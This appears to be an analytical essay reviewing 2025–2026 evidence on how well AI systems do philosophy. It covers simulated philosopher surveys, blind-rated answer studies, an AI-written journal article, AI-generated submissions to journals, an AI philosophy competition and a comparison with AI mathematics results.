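*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested whether AI systems can answer survey questions for philosophers, which would be a cheap way to find out what philosophers think. Shi and Haupt used the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers who had posted some of their answers to the PhilPapers questions. They told each model a philosopher's specialities, interests, graduation year and place of doctorate, and asked it to answer as that person would. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and a version of one of these, Llama 3.1, that they had trained further on philosophers' survey answers.

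The simulated philosophers agreed with one another more than the real ones did. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, which was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' variances of 0.026 to 0.043. The models also gave specialists in a field a typical set of views, even where the survey data show no such pattern. Extra training made the relations between Llama's answers to different questions more realistic, but it reduced the variance of those answers from 0.042 to 0.028.

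Some of this false consensus comes from the method, because Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most probable answer. About two-thirds of philosophers are atheists, so if the profiles say nothing about religion, a model that always gives the best guess will report that every philosopher in the sample is an atheist. Sampling answers in proportion to their probability would remove this effect, but not the invented views of specialists. The comparison is also uneven because the real philosophers answered only 19% of the questions on average, while the models answered 36% to 70%.

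These results are a good reason not to substitute a panel of simulated philosophers for a survey, because anyone looking for convergence in the panel would see agreement that doesn't exist. They also count against relying on agreement between several copies or lines of models, at least until somebody has checked that the lines differ. They are weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

### Professors against chatbots

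*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars and students in China. Each year the participants wrote questions they thought would best distinguish a person from a machine. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one of the questions, and a current OpenAI model answered them all. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them, using criteria they had drawn up together.

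| Year | Model | Average score, AI | Average score, philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI's answers scored higher on all six criteria. The gap was widest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and narrowest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews, however, the participants were more convinced than before that AI can't do real philosophy. One said that its attempts at synthesis merely spliced concepts together, and another that it never questions the framework of a problem.

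*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) discusses the version of the study published this year, in which the researchers describe this mismatch as a failure to update firm beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg suspects that some of it is defensive. But the participants could be consistent if they were objecting that there was no thinker behind the text. Someone who believes philosophy must come from lived experience can give a machine's essay high marks and still deny that the machine was philosophising. That distinction matters much less to someone who only wants a good answer.

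The scores are weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was a better philosopher than the professors. Only four of the 16 raters were professors when the study began, several were undergraduates, and some dropped out. Participants received 40 yuan a year, so the experts had little reason to spend long on their answers. Eleven human answers a year is also a very small sample, and quick answers alone are not enough to judge a philosopher. Within two years, the gap went from 0.60 in the philosophers' favour to 0.44 in the AI's. This change is more informative than the scores themselves because the same weaknesses affected every round.

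### What newer models may change

None of these three studies included a model from 2026. The newest models in the critique study date from August 2025, and the newest in the simulation study, GPT-5.1, came out that November. The last model that Meng and colleagues tested, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025. Scores on judging critiques and writing short answers rose quickly from one generation of models to the next, so the three studies' results are a lower limit on how well current systems do these tasks.

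The false consensus may not shrink in the same way. GPT-5.1's answers varied slightly less than those of GPT-4o, which is about eighteen months older. Repeating the critique study would be cheap, but the results will be less informative if developers train models on the same data, because a model could then learn to predict Cooper's ratings without getting better at philosophy.

### An article written mostly by Claude

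In July 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Its only listed author is Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

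Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, says the article was written entirely by AI, a stronger claim than Goldstein himself makes. She reports that he included a description of how he worked with Claude, and that the journal's editor, Jason Brennan, said the publisher doesn't allow AI systems to be authors. According to Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, the journal published the piece to start a debate about scholarship and disclosure. Goldstein's post about the article on Daily Nous drew more than 340 comments.

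Publication in such a journal shows that a 2026 system can write professional philosophy under close supervision. It is poor evidence of what the system could do alone, because a specialist chose the thesis and caught the errors. The journal also had a reason to publish this article that wouldn't apply to an ordinary one. Working this way speeds up philosophy only if supervising Claude takes an expert less time than writing the paper, and the expert reads the drafts as critically as a stranger's work.

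### A system built for philosophy

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, who had argued that philosophers should develop AI tools, are now building one called Pensatura. Clay (2026) describes it in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*. A user asks a philosophical question, and the system divides the work among AI tasks that look into sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on or challenge them. Each argument in the record includes its premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and other arguments can be made against that claim. The working prototype uses the proof assistant Lean to check arguments it has put into formal logic, and it has some means of assigning probabilities. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

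This design addresses Ross's complaint that philosophers don't use one another's results. A philosopher who didn't want to take a conclusion on trust could trace it back to its premises and reject the one she disbelieved. But Lean can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its premises. The probability of a premise such as "whatever is conceivable is possible" has to come from a person's or a model's judgment.

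Pensatura's makers aim to give decision-makers exceptional philosophical judgment on demand. A description of how the system works can't establish that its judgment is that good. A fair test would give the same questions to Pensatura, an ordinary chatbot and a few well-paid philosophers, and have specialists look for errors in all the answers without knowing the source of each. If Pensatura did no better than the chatbot, its elaborate record would add little except a way to check the answers.

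### Floods of submissions

Most AI-assisted philosophy comes with less explanation than Goldstein gave. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran a detection program on 11,954 papers published since 2021. He estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 was written with some help from AI, and thinks AI-generated papers are increasingly clogging preprint servers, where authors post work before publication.

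*How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) notes that the estimated share of papers with AI-generated text depends on which detector is used and how many false alarms are tolerated. If a program flagged 12% of papers but also wrongly flagged 5% of those written without AI, the true share would be only about 7%. The figure also doesn't measure quality, since a careful author might use AI to improve her English.

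Journals reject most of what they receive, so editors and referees deal with more AI writing than appears in print. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that some referees' reports are AI-written too. Strohmaier, who is optimistic about AI in philosophy, says many of the submissions are of dubious quality. In his experience, models tend to dwell on minor technical points and struggle to produce truly original ideas. If the slow step in philosophy is getting people to read and use one another's work, a large number of mediocre papers will slow it further, even if each takes little effort to write.

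### Is a human author evidence?

Schwitzgebel thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, and he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy either. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes his reason, which is about evidence of evidence. An argument is evidence for a view, and a reader with unlimited time could assess the argument directly, but real readers have to decide what to read. If an expert human wrote a text, that is some evidence that its view is worth thinking about, and stronger evidence than if an AI model had written it.

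Suppose that 20% of papers by human experts deserve a careful reading but only 2% of AI-written ones do (these numbers are invented). A referee who reads fifty papers a year would find ten such papers if she read only the experts' work, and one if she read only the AI-written work. She would be right to start with the experts' papers, even if the best AI-written paper were as good as the best human one.

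A defender of Goldstein could reply that an expert can vouch for a text without having written it. Goldstein chose the thesis, checked the drafts and put his name to the article, so readers have much the same reason to take it seriously as if he had written every sentence. On this view, journals should ask for a responsible expert and needn't care who did the writing. An expert's endorsement seems to distinguish such an article from me-too emails and mass submissions, but only if the expert has to give up or risk something to endorse it.

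Vouching for a paper takes far less work than writing one. Someone who writes two papers a year could approve fifty in the same time, and readers would then learn much less from that approval. To prevent this, journals could limit how many AI-written papers one person may submit. Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on the two percentages staying far apart. If blind ratings of full-length papers ever matched what Meng and colleagues found for short answers, human authorship would stop being a useful sign of quality, though readers might still prefer human authors for other reasons.

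### The AI Philosophy Competition

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell set up the first AI Philosophy Competition to show the profession what AI can do. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. Humans could give some guidance, but AI had to produce most of each essay, and entrants had to explain their method in a report. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The judges include Chalmers, Cappelen, Greaves and Tarsney. Forethought is funding the prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, plus another $5,000 for creative methods.

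AI agents could also enter, but only with a human custodian who gave a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a message from an agent calling itself Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and asked for help because of this rule.

A win will show only that an essay was the best of the AI-produced entries, which could all be poor. The competition has no human essays for comparison, so the judges' comments on quality will be more informative than the ranking. It would be impressive if several judges said they had learned something new about a subject they work on, and less so if they only found the winner good enough to publish, since journals have already published AI-assisted work.

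Human selection will also be hard to separate from the AI's ability. Suppose one in 200 AI essays is excellent. An entrant who generated 500 would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one, but would then need to recognise it. The method reports should help distinguish entrants who picked the best essay by hand from those whose system picked it.

The Marc Sanders Foundation's prizes for 2027 may allow a better comparison. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the foundation will run its usual prize in the philosophy of mind alongside a one-time prize that allows but doesn't require AI assistance. Entrants for the new prize must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI. If enough of them don't use it, the judges will be comparing assisted and unassisted essays without knowing which is which. But authors choose which prize to enter,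 so the new one may receive few essays written without AI.

### The contrast with mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems in mathematics, all produced by a model not yet available to the public. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) cites the company's figure of about three hours of computing for the average result. Two days after the release, Strohmaier could not point to a documented equivalent in philosophy.

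Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, said that nobody could read the manuscripts without help from AI, but that mathematicians had a lot to learn from them. Mathematicians can tolerate hard-to-read writing because a proof is either correct or not, and a patient expert or a proof assistant can check it line by line. A philosophical essay has to persuade its readers that the premises are true, so one that nobody can follow achieves very little. Strohmaier expects bad prose to matter less when AI searches for counterexamples to formal theories, which is the part of philosophy most like mathematics.

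Mathematicians also agree in advance on which problems are open and what would solve them. Nobody could compile a list of 337 philosophical results by that standard. If a model wrote a sound argument for compatibilism, incompatibilists would deny one of its premises, as they do with people's arguments, and the number of documented solutions would still be zero. The contrast with mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI reasons badly about philosophy than it first appears.

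A model may still reason worse about philosophy than about mathematics, because developers can train models on computer-checked proofs and, as Strohmaier points out, haven't trained them specifically to have original philosophical ideas. Population ethics would be a good test of how much of the difference comes from being able to check proofs. A model that can settle open problems in topology should be able to prove many impossibility theorems like Arrhenius's. If philosophers found hardly any of these theorems worth reading, the obstacle would be the choice of axioms.
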